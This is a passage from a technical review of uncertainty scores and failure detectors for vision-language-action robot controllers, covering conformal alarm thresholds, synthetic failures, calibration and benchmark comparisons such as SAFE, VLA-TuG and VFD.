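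### Which alterations the scores detected

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus measure the controller's performance, whereas Keller and colleagues used similar alterations to test uncertainty scores. They trained SmolVLA on 379 demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks, altered its inputs, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated altered from unaltered starting situations of the same task. This AUROC therefore measures how well a score detects the alteration, not how well it detects failure.

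Some of the kernel variance heads that Keller and colleagues tested read only one input (a camera image from one of the two cameras, the instruction or the robot's state) before the network mixes it with the others. The two heads described earlier, on the vision-language model and on the action head, read all the inputs together. Keller and colleagues also tested VFD, the disagreement between two trained controllers.

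| Alteration | Best single-input head | Vision-language model | Action head | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typo in a word that names no object | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Workspace camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 75% of the target hidden in the workspace image | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wrist image black | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
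| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Target rotated by 90° | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Arm's starting joint angles changed by 0.1 radians | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Familiar instruction from another task, with its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average over all 17 alterations was 0.81 for the head on the vision-language model, 0.86 for the one on the action head and 0.80 for VFD. All three detected a typo in an unimportant word more reliably than a rotated or largely hidden target. This is unhelpful for a robot, because a grasp depends on the target's orientation, not on the instruction's spelling.

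In the last row of the table, the instruction and the scene are each familiar from training but their combination is not, so the single-input heads cannot detect a problem. Other heads read the same parts of the input after the network has mixed them. Of these, the instruction head reached an AUROC of 0.81 and the state head reached 0.99, even though the robot's state had not changed. The network evidently passes information about the mismatch from one part of the input to another.

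VFD's AUROC of 0.97 for this mismatch also shows that disagreement can reveal an impossible instruction, at least for this controller. But a new, feasible combination of a familiar instruction and a familiar scene might raise the scores just as much, so the result does not establish that high scores are specific to impossible instructions. To test this, the experimenter could withhold some feasible combinations from training and check whether they get lower scores than the impossible ones.

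Keller and colleagues also altered inputs at step 100 of a rollout and compared the next 50 steps with the same steps of an unaltered run. Switching to another task's instruction gave an AUROC of 0.92 for VFD. The new instruction named absent objects in eight of the ten tasks and was feasible in the other two, but the published AUROC combines both cases. The switch also slightly raised the scores of the camera and state heads, because the robot began to move differently and reached unfamiliar positions.

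A strong paraphrase during the rollout gave an AUROC of 0.90 for VFD, while adding "do not" to the instruction gave 0.63. The paraphrase leaves the task unchanged and the negation reverses it, so VFD responded more to the harmless change. The heads on the vision-language model and the action head also scored higher for the paraphrase (0.97 and 0.95) than for the negation (0.83 and 0.78). This supports the earlier concern that a score may respond more to unfamiliar wording than to meaning.

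An alteration that every score detects does not always stop a robot from completing its task. With a black wrist image, SmolVLA completed no tasks. But when Fei and colleagues blacked out the third-person camera and left the wrist camera on, three controllers still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts. The two studies used different controllers.

### Failures made from successful demonstrations

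The alterations described so far change the controller's input, and the robot may still succeed. Another approach alters a successful motion so that it is certain to fail. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) automated this in *AHA* with a program called FailGen, which uses scripted demonstrations in a simulator. Each demonstration consists of keyframes, the main poses that the arm must reach.

FailGen makes seven kinds of change. The gripper may fail to close on the object, or it may close and then loosen while carrying it. FailGen can also shift a keyframe's position, give it the wrong rotation or leave out a necessary rotation. It can put keyframes in the wrong order, so that the arm carries a cube to a drawer before opening the drawer, for example, or apply the movements for one object to another. FailGen tries these changes at every keyframe of a task, and the simulator's success check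 identifies those that make the task fail. FailGen then pairs images of the motion with a question about whether the step succeeded and an answer that explains the failure. The training set contains 49,000 such examples from 79 tasks.

Duan and colleagues used synthetic failures to train AHA, a vision-language model that judges whether a step has succeeded. AHA was correct on 70.2% of new simulated examples made with FailGen and on 64.3% of examples from a real robot. GPT-4o, given five worked examples, reached 61.1% and 57.1%. Training on synthetic failures therefore seems to help with real ones too, although AHA still misjudged more than a third of the real examples.

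These failures include slips in ordinary scenes, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to miss. But FailGen cannot directly test an uncertainty score, because no learned controller chooses the motion. A researcher could show the images to a controller and compute its score, but the score would measure the controller's response to another system's mistake. AED's interventions have a similar limitation, since an experimenter causes those errors.

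FailGen also gives each failure a clear cause from a fixed list. A learned controller may instead drift slowly, hesitate, or recover from one mistake and then make another. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not cover every kind of failure, and suggest running trained controllers to collect more varied failures.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, extended the approach to faulty plans and to recordings of real robots. They could not change the motion in an existing recording and found image-editing models too physically unreliable, so they created failures in two other ways. In some examples they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the images. In others they replaced the final image with the first, so that the robot appeared to have made no progress. This second change produces almost the same pair of images as PETNet's cue with a still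 arm, but in *Guardian* the pair correctly represents a failed attempt.

Pacaud and colleagues also checked whether their synthetic failures resemble real ones. They ran a learned controller on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures per task by hand. The kinds of failure occurred in roughly the same proportions as in the synthetic data. This supports their choice of categories, but a synthetic failure can still look different from a real one in the same category.

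Guardian, the model Pacaud and colleagues trained, judged 77% of attempts by a real robot arm correctly, no better than GPT-4o, which had not trained on the synthetic failures. Guardian did better than GPT-4o on plans for the same robot, judging 89% correctly compared with 85%. However, Pacaud and colleagues had made the faulty plans in this test with the same method as those in the training data, which may have favoured Guardian.

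The table compares the alterations by what they test and whether researchers measured a controller's performance under them.

| Alteration | What it tests | Was performance measured? |
|---|---|---|
| PETNet's four synthesised cues | Whether the variance rises for cues that look strange and show no clear task | No, only the average standard deviation |
| Strange but clear cues, and ordinary but unclear ones | Whether the variance responds to missing task information or to unusual images | Not yet tested on PETNet |
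| LIBERO-PRO | Whether a controller copes with changed objects, positions, wording, surroundings or goals | Yes |
| LIBERO-Plus | Which of seven factors reduce success, alone or in pairs | Yes |
| Single inputs altered before the rollout | Which changes each uncertainty score detects | Yes, for many of the changes |
| Familiar instruction in the wrong familiar scene | Whether a score detects an unfamiliar combination | Success is impossible because the objects are absent |
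| Inputs altered during the rollout | Whether a score rises after a sudden change | No, only detection of the change |
| FailGen's altered motions | Whether a detector recognises seven kinds of failure | No learned controller acts, and every altered motion fails |
| Guardian's altered instructions and final images | Whether a detector notices that the images do not show the requested result | No learned controller acts, and the alteration determines the label |

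## From a score to an alarm

A robot can respond to a score only after someone has chosen an alarm level. Recorded failures would help, but they are often scarce, so many detectors use a level based on successful rollouts alone.

### A threshold from successes

The usual method is split conformal prediction. It is called "split" because the rollouts that set the level must play no part in training the controller or the score. Suppose the robot has completed $n$ such rollouts successfully. A single moment above the level is enough to raise an alarm, so what matters in each rollout is its highest score, $M_i$. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, where

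$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If a new successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest recorded maximum only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, so

$$P\big(M_{\text{new}} > M_{(k)}\big) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The table applies the formula to a limit of 5%.

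| Recorded successes | $k$ | Threshold | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | None, because there is no 19th value | No alarm is possible |
| 19 | 19 | Largest maximum | 5.0% |
| 20 | 20 | Largest maximum | 4.8% |
| 50 | 49 | 49th smallest, or second largest | 3.9% |
| 200 | 191 | 191st smallest | 5.0% |

With fewer than 19 successes, no finite threshold gives the guarantee. A threshold set at the largest of 18 maxima, for example, has a false-alarm probability of 1/19, or 5.3%.

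The argument holds whatever the score measures, so a score made of random numbers would get the same guarantee. With 50 recorded successes, it would flag 3.9% of both new successes and failures. A conformal threshold therefore limits false alarms on successful rollouts similar to the recorded ones, but does not guarantee that it will catch failures.

The limit also holds only on average over the sets of successes that might have been recorded. With 20 recorded successes, the true false-alarm rate is above 10% if all 20 maxima fall in the lowest 90% of possible values, which has a chance of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. With 50, the chance of a rate above 10% falls to about 3%.

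The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Xu and colleagues set thresholds from ordinary successes on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They then changed the folding task by crumpling the towel and adding an unfamiliar spatula, and the wiping task by swapping the towel for a green one. Most scores became less accurate, in some cases because nearly every rollout raised an alarm. Even successful rollouts were often slow or jerky, so they suggest that some of these alarms were reasonable. In simulation, where they raised a camera by 10 cm during the rollout, the old thresholds still worked well. A new threshold can be set from successes in the new setting, but the robot has no valid alarm while it collects them.

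### A threshold that changes during the rollout

Even in a successful rollout, a score may be low while the hand crosses open space and much higher during a grasp, when the hand hides the object. A constant threshold has to be above the peak during the grasp, so it misses a smaller but abnormal rise earlier. FAIL-Detect, the system of Xu and colleagues, uses a threshold that follows the score's usual course over a rollout.

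FAIL-Detect divides the recorded successes into two groups. The first gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$ and a width $w_t$, which describes how much scores normally deviate at that step. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, with scores $s_t^{\,j}$, the system finds the largest deviation above the average, measured in widths:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{\,j} - \mu_t}{w_t}, \qquad \eta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$$

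Here $h$ is the conformal threshold for these deviations, and $\eta_t$ is the alarm level at step $t$. Xu and colleagues print the difference in $D_j$ with the opposite sign, which would measure drops below the average. The form given here measures rises above the average, as an upper limit requires.

Suppose the average score is 2 and the width is 0.5 while the hand crosses open space, and the average is 8 and the width is 2 during the grasp. If $h$ is 1.5, the alarm level is 2.75 in open space and 11 during the grasp. A score of 5 in open space then raises an alarm, which it would not do if the level were 11 throughout.

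Xu and colleagues compared constant and time-varying thresholds on STAC, the score that compares successive batches of predictions. The time-varying threshold raised alarms earlier on average in all eight simulated settings. When the robot had to put a square nut on a peg, the average alarm time fell from step 352 to step 119, while successful rollouts took 151 steps. Accuracy, weighted so that caught failures count more when failures are rarer, improved in five settings and fell in three. The largest fall was from 0.72 to 0.46.

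A constant threshold is safer when there are few successful rollouts, because it does not require dividing them into groups. On the real robot, five of the eight time-varying thresholds had only 12 to 18 rollouts in the second group, too few for the intended 5% limit. With 12 rollouts, the lowest possible limit is 1/13, or 7.7%. In two of the five cases, the groups contained 6 and 14 rollouts, so a constant threshold based on all 20 would have met the 5% limit.

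Irregular timing is another reason to prefer a constant threshold. If the arm in the example above starts its grasp early, the usual score of 8 may occur while the alarm level is still 2.75, causing a false alarm. The same happens with a late grasp if the level has already fallen again. Differences in timing among the recorded successes would widen the band, but a new cause of early or late grasps could still produce false alarms.

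### Training a detector on failures

Recorded failures can also be used to train the score itself. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses the features in a VLA's final layer, just before the network converts them into actions. Each training rollout is labelled as a success or failure, but nobody has to label when the failure happened.

In the simpler of its two versions, a small network converts the features at step $\tau$ into a value $p_\tau$ between 0 and 1. The score is the running total of these values, and the training loss depends on the outcome:

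$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} p_\tau, \qquad L = \begin{cases} \sum_t (t - s_t) & \text{if the rollout failed} \\ \sum_t s_t & \text{if it succeeded} \end{cases}$$

If the values at three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. The loss is 2.5 if the rollout succeeded and 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.5 if it failed. Training pushes the values towards 0 in successes and towards 1 in failures.

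Because each value counts in every later total, early steps have the most influence on the loss. For a failed rollout of $T$ steps, the loss equals

$$L = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T-\tau+1)(1-p_\tau)$$

In a rollout of 100 steps, the first step has 100 times the weight of the last. This encourages early alarms, but the early labels are the least reliable, since a robot that drops a pot at step 60 may have done nothing wrong at step 1. The score is also not a probability, because if 60% of equally weighted training rollouts with the same features failed, the loss would be lowest at $p_\tau = 1$, not at 0.6.

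Gu and colleagues set a time-varying threshold for their detector, SAFE, from successes on the training tasks, and also tested it on tasks not used in training. Across four simulated combinations of controller and benchmark, its average AUROC on these new tasks was 0.78. The best alternative, which measured distances to stored successes and failures, reached 0.74. On two of the four combinations, a score that needs no examples of failure was slightly better than either version of SAFE. For example, STAC reached 0.853 with one controller, compared with 0.845 for the better version of SAFE.

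### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented VLA-TuG, a detector that also uses a VLA's features but trains only on the part of a failed rollout before the failure. Features recorded after a cup has fallen show what a failed rollout looks like but help little in predicting the fall. A vision-language model marked the moment of each failure in the videos.

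The evaluation measured the share of failures flagged by the time they occurred, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. A score unrelated to failure would reach at most 20%. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, VLA-TuG reached 39.0%. The same network reached only 21.6% when trained with SAFE's labels, which treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure, so the choice of training steps matters.

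The comparison with SAFE is less one-sided. The better version of SAFE reached 30.1% on new skills, but it led VLA-TuG by 42.3% to 40.2% on new tasks with familiar skills. On unseen tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG reached 25.8% and SAFE 25.1%, a difference far smaller than the variation between test runs.

VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet two targets, a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. The method for setting it, Learn-then-Test, goes through a list of possible thresholds and accepts one only if the recorded rollouts make it very unlikely that the threshold misses either target. To keep the overall risk of accepting a bad threshold to 10% in a search with 40 starting points, each test has to meet a level of 0.1/40, or 0.0025.

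Suppose the false-alarm limit is 20% and there are 80 recorded successes. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the chance of six or fewer false alarms would be 0.0018, and the chance of seven or fewer would be 0.0053. The test's cutoff lies between these two probabilities, so a threshold passes with six false alarms but not with seven. The observed rate must therefore be 7.5% or lower to support a limit of 20%. Similarly, to support a target of catching 35% of failures in time, a threshold must catch about 50 of 100 recorded failures in time. If no threshold passes both tests, the method abstains.

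These requirements take far more data than a conformal threshold does. Even a threshold that raised no false alarms would need 117 recorded successes to pass a 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 19 for the conformal guarantee. Podolinsky and colleagues had 66 to 90 successes per run, too few for a 5% limit. When the requirements are met, the limit holds with 90% probability for the particular threshold in use, and not only on average.

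In every run where the method accepted a threshold, it met both targets on new rollouts of familiar tasks. A constant conformal threshold on the same detector stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which limits only the average false-alarm rate. With a limit of 20%, for example, that average was 19.2%.

No guarantee covers unseen tasks, but Podolinsky and colleagues counted how often the false-alarm limit held on them. The percentages for VLA-TuG include only the runs with an accepted threshold, while those for the conformal thresholds include all 14 runs.

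| False-alarm limit | Runs with an accepted threshold | Limit held: VLA-TuG | Limit held: constant conformal | Limit held: time-varying conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

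Podolinsky and colleagues summarise this as up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of seven runs, and the method abstained in seven more. The 21% excludes the 29% in the table and both conformal results at the 10% limit, where VLA-TuG accepted no threshold. Of the runs with an accepted threshold, 57% to 90% met the target for catching failures in time.

The advantage is still large at most limits, but much of it comes from VLA-TuG's higher thresholds. With a limit of 20%, VLA-TuG averaged 15.5% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. The constant conformal threshold with a limit of 10% gave almost the same result (15.6% and 35.3%). A user who expects conditions to change could therefore get similar behaviour by choosing a stricter conformal limit, but without the warning that an abstention provides or any guarantee about missed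 failures.

With both targets, one can also calculate how far to trust an alarm. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, at least a share $\beta$ of failures raise an alarm and at most a share $\alpha$ of successes do, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

About 58% of rollouts failed in these experiments, so with targets of $\beta = 0.35$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, at least 71% of alarms are correct. If only 10% of rollouts failed, the same targets would guarantee that at least 16% of alarms are correct.

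### Turning a score into a probability of success

A person deciding whether to step in may prefer a probability to an alarm. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a robot's confidence as calibrated if it matches how often the robot succeeds. Of all rollouts with a confidence of 80%, for example, 80% should succeed. They studied VLAs that choose each part of an action from a fixed list of options and assign a probability to every option. The average probability of the chosen options, $c$, is the raw confidence. Platt scaling then converts it into a probability of success:

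$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

Recorded successes and failures determine $a$ and $b$. If $a = 10$ and $b = -7$, a raw confidence of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.88, and 0.6 becomes 0.27.

Raw confidence was best calibrated about halfway through a rollout. Before the first movement the controller has little information, and near the end its confidence in the next movement may still be high even if the robot has already knocked over a bottle. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error of one controller, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%. All these experiments were in simulation.

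A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless as an alarm. If a controller succeeds in 90% of rollouts, a constant forecast of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives failures and successes the same score. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested such a forecast on $\pi_{0.5}$. It had a lower calibration error than their own method (0.017 against 0.062), but its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, while their method's was 0.876.

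VLAConf needs failures only for the final conversion into a probability. To build the score, it assigns a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s to every moment of the successful demonstrations. A small network then learns to predict these lists from the VLA's features and the step number. If the same situation occurs $n$ times, the best prediction for each entry is the average of $n$ random signs, which has an expected square of $1/n$. The squared prediction is about 1 for a situation that occurred once, 0.25 for one that occurred four times and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A high value indicates that the situation is rare in successful demonstrations. The step number helps because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after it.

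Platt scaling turns the running average of these values into a probability of success. Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on successes and failures, but its AUROC was only 0.731, so successful demonstrations can provide most of the information in a good score. For altered tasks, however, they refitted Platt scaling's two parameters on labelled rollouts of those tasks, so the results do not show how reliable the probabilities are after an unexpected change.

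Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the controller instead of adding a detector. Training compares moments from a successful and a failed rollout of the same task, at about the same fraction of their length. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the raw confidences at these moments, the loss is

$$\big[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\big]^2$$

If the success has a confidence of 0.7 and the failure 0.6, the loss is 0.01, and it reaches 0 once the success's confidence is 0.2 higher than the failure's. On 100 simulated test situations, this training raised the AUROC from 0.449 to 0.739. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, but with three training runs the fall could be due to chance. A separate linear detector on the unchanged controller reached an AUROC of 0.644, and the 95% interval for CalVLA's improvement over it was −0.01 to 0.20. On this evidence, the separate detector is the more cautious choice because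 it cannot make the robot's actions worse.

### What failures cost and what they add

For the real-robot test of SAFE, Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, a total of 780 rollouts. Collecting 30 failures takes more rollouts when the controller is better, about 150 if it succeeds 80% of the time and about 600 if it succeeds 95% of the time. A conformal threshold with a 5% limit needs only 19 successes, which take about 20 to 24 rollouts with these controllers.

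Labelling failed rollouts costs little. Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per rollout to have a model mark the time and type of failure. Producing the rollouts is the main difficulty, and Godwin points out that failures can damage a physical robot or endanger people. He suggests using existing records of supervised attempts, along with simulated failures checked against real ones.

Examples of failure help a detector most when the robot will repeat the tasks on which it failed. In one set of VLA-TuG's experiments, the early-detection measure on familiar tasks was 67.8% for VLA-TuG and 24.6% for STAC, which needs no such examples. On tasks that required a new skill, the results were 39.0% and 21.5%. A third detector, which compared Mahalanobis distances to past successes and failures, fell from 71.2% to 15.9%, below STAC. A detector that uses failures can therefore do worse on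 new tasks than one that doesn't, depending on how it uses them.

A detector trained on successes still needs to be tested on some failures, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many it misses. If it catches 24 of 30 failures, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

### After the alarm

The simplest response is to stop, which is sensible before the gripper touches anything but less so when the robot is holding a full glass. Zollo and Zemel illustrate a rule that stops the robot only if its confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is close to an object. In one simulated rollout, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, it would have interrupted a grasp that eventually succeeded.

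Another demonstration helps if the robot is uncertain which object to move, but not if the object is slipping. A system that uses PETNet should also check that the new cue agrees with the old one, because the combined variance does not reflect whether they agree. Thakur and colleagues' learner requests demonstrations for a different purpose, to retrain the controller.

The robot can also hand over to a person or a better controller. In a simulated test by Huang and colleagues, an expert controller briefly took over in 30 of 300 rollouts, chosen by VLAConf's score. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, a gain of 18 successful rollouts, compared with only three when they chose 27 rollouts at random. However, the score-based selection used each rollout's highest score over a complete earlier run, which a live alarm would not have. More help was not always better either, since success was only 92.0%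 when the expert stepped in during 30% of rollouts.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, so the system can choose a matching correction. In one demonstration, the robot paused and moved its gripper towards the correct compartment before continuing. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the predicted type was right in 21.7% of cases, averaged over the types, compared with 20% for guessing.

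A correction can also ruin a rollout that was going well. Let $f$ be the share of rollouts that would fail, $d$ the share of these that the detector flags, and $q$ its false-alarm rate. If a correction rescues a failing rollout with probability $r$ and spoils a good one with probability $b$, the success rate changes by

$$f\,d\,r - (1-f)\,q\,b$$

With $f = 0.2$, $d = 0.7$, $r = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, a false-alarm rate of 20% gives a gain of 2.2 percentage points, while a rate of 50% gives a loss of 5 points.

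The correction trial by Yeh and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Without correction, the controller succeeded in 80.56% of attempts. Corrections triggered by PrObe, their best detector, raised this to 82.22%, while those triggered by a poor detector lowered it to 71.67%. These percentages are consistent with 360 attempts per condition, the number in their tests of the button task. If that is the number here, the gain is six attempts and could easily be chance, but the loss is 32 attempts and probably real, so a poor alarm can be worse than none.

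A score can also be useful without an alarm level. The SAVE procedure of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues uses VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect next. It needs only a ranking of tasks and starting views, so it requires neither a conformal threshold nor recorded failures. A ranking error may waste a demonstration, but it does not interrupt a robot in the middle of a task.

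## Does uncertainty predict failure? The measurements

An alarm or a ranking is useful only if high uncertainty scores tend to accompany failure. Thakur and colleagues found this link on their pendulum, but a robot that handles objects can fail in many more ways. The evidence on manipulation begins with a small test of PETNet in 2020 and continues with much larger experiments on VLAs in 2026.

### Success with high-variance cues

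Matsushima and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns what typical data look like and flags the rest, on the variances of cues from PETNet's training tasks. They assumed that 1% of these cues were abnormal. The classifier flagged some of the cues for the 74 held-out tasks, and the robot's success rate was about 10% lower with flagged cues than with the others. They do not state whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points. PETNet succeeded in 72.5% of all attempts, so either way it apparently still succeeded with most flagged cues.

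Nor do they state how many cues the classifier flagged, and the strength of the evidence depends on this number. Suppose that 44 of the 444 attempts used a flagged cue. At a success rate of 72%, the standard error for 44 independent attempts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{44}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points is then only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. If the classifier flagged 1% of the attempts, the share assumed in training, there would be only four of them and the standard error would be 22 points. The gap would reach two standard errors only with about 100 flagged attempts.

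Even if a gap of this size were real, uncertainty would be a poor alarm for failures. With a gap of exactly 10 points, the 44 flagged attempts would include 16 of the 122 failures. The alarm would catch 13% of failures and also stop 9% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

The choice of classifier raises another doubt. It is a one-class support vector machine with a linear kernel, which separates most of the training data from the origin with a flat boundary and flags points on the origin's side. Variances are never negative, so on raw variances it would flag cues with a low weighted sum of variances. Matsushima and colleagues report that every flagged cue had a large variance in at least one dimension. That would make sense if they had first taken logarithms, which turn small variances into large negative numbers, but they do not mention doing so.

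The success rate also counts pushing the wrong object and pushing the right object badly as the same failure. Task uncertainty should predict only the first. Some held-out objects may be both hard to recognise and hard to push, which would link variance to failure even if the robot always chose correctly. Counting how often the robot pushed the wrong object would test the variance more directly.

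### Five scores on altered tasks

Lee and Har compared how well five scores predict failure in 6,000 simulated rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$, 500 in each of 12 groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. The scores were PFD, which makes random changes to a controller's weights, the distance to the nearest cluster centre, random network distillation (RND), action-chunk entropy (ACE) and the variance of sampled actions. The table gives each score's AUROC.

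| Alteration and task group | Success rate | Clustering | RND | ACE | Sampling | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved: Spatial | 43.8% | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Objects moved: Object | 21.0% | 0.369 | 0.604 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.640 |
| Objects moved: Goal | 32.8% | 0.648 | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.891 |
| Objects moved: Long | 11.0% | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
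| New surroundings: Spatial | 42.2% | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.888 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| New surroundings: Object | 75.8% | 0.409 | 0.559 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
| New surroundings: Goal | 51.6% | 0.776 | 0.832 | 0.906 | 0.736 | 0.874 |
| New surroundings: Long | 70.8% | 0.624 | 0.747 | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| New object appearance: Spatial | 97.8% | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.947 |
| New object appearance: Object | 93.6% | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.848 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
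| New object appearance: Goal | 84.8% | 0.561 | 0.732 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
| New object appearance: Long | 66.6% | 0.362 | 0.542 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.878 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

The three scores based on actions did much better on average than the two based on the controller's features. This supports the view that unfamiliar features often accompany harmless changes. But the two feature-based scores were the best on Spatial tasks with new surroundings.

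PFD's lead over ACE is small and uneven. Each came first in five of the 12 groups. About three quarters of the difference between their averages comes from the Object tasks with moved objects. Without that group, PFD averages 0.886 and ACE 0.880. ACE also had far fewer samples here than in FIPER.

In the group that accounts for most of PFD's lead, three scores had results below 0.5, meaning they tended to be lower for failures than for successes. An alarm on high values would have been worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that the robot went confidently to the object's old position, so its sampled actions agreed and its internal features looked normal. PFD had the best result in this group, but 0.640 is still weak.

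The average also gives equal weight to groups with very different numbers of failures. The Long tasks with moved objects had 445 failures, while the Spatial tasks with new object appearance had only 11. Each failure in the smaller group has a weight of 1/11 in the AUROC, so if one failure's score moved from above every success to below every success, the AUROC would fall by 0.09, four times the gap between RND and PFD in that group.

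RND predicted failure best on the real robot. In the 50 rollouts with the black cup, its AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.862 for PFD, 0.822 for clustering, 0.803 for sampling and 0.716 for ACE. With the alarm threshold set from successful rollouts with the green cup, balanced accuracy was 0.908 for RND and 0.825 for PFD.

All 50 of these rollouts used the black cup, so its colour alone cannot explain RND's success. The score must have responded to something that differed between rollouts, perhaps the arm drifting into positions it never reached in successful attempts. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is more closely tied to failure when the robot performs a single task in a fixed workspace. However, the sample is small. A common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04 for RND's AUROC and 0.06 for PFD's, so another 50 rollouts could change the ranking.

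### Fewer false alarms, but more missed failures

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested VFD, which measures disagreement between separately fine-tuned models, in three settings. They recorded 200 rollouts on Push-T, a 2D simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target; 1,800 on LIBERO-Plus; and 152 on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for the next best method, the flow-based logpZO.

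VFD led because it raised fewer false alarms. Averaged over the three settings, it left 81% of successes unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND, both of which score the controller's input. VFD caught 63% of failures, fewer than the roughly 70% implied by the results for each of the other two. Performance varied widely between settings, as the results for LIBERO-Plus and the real robot show.

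| Score | LIBERO-Plus: failures caught | LIBERO-Plus: successes unflagged | Real robot: failures caught | Real robot: successes unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 92% | 66% | 60% | 87% |
| logpZO | 99% | 37% | 90% | 49% |
| RND | 99% | 35% | 98% | 40% |
| ACE | 75% | 75% | 22% | 85% |
| STAC | 65% | 75% | 4% | 83% |

On LIBERO-Plus, logpZO and RND raised an alarm in almost every failed rollout, but also in nearly two thirds of the successful ones. VFD distinguished failures from successes better, but it still flagged 34% of successes at a threshold meant to flag about 10%. The threshold came from successes on unaltered tasks, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus.

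VFD loses its advantage on the real robot when late alarms count for less. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues also report a measure in which a caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes, so an alarm halfway through the longest recorded rollout counts for half. By this measure, logpZO scored 0.64, RND 0.61 and VFD 0.58. VFD also caught only 30% of failures when the robot had to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it. Its balanced accuracy on that task was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for logpZO.

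The researchers left reworded instructions out of the LIBERO-Plus detection test because SmolVLA succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts. VFD's 92% therefore applies to failures after changes to the cameras, images, scene or starting position. It does not show whether VFD predicts failures caused by an unusual or unsuitable instruction.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues also tested whether VFD ranks whole tasks correctly. They averaged the score over the opening views of each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks and compared each average with the task's success rate. They repeated this after each round of training on new demonstrations. GU, another disagreement score, treats the models' predicted actions as samples from a Gaussian. The average rank correlations are below, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

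| Controller | VFD | GU | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.29 |

On all three controllers, VFD was the best of the scores tested, but its correlation was much lower on FastWAM, which learns to predict future images as well as actions. ACE's correlation was negative on FastWAM, meaning that the controller's sampled actions varied more on tasks where it succeeded more often.

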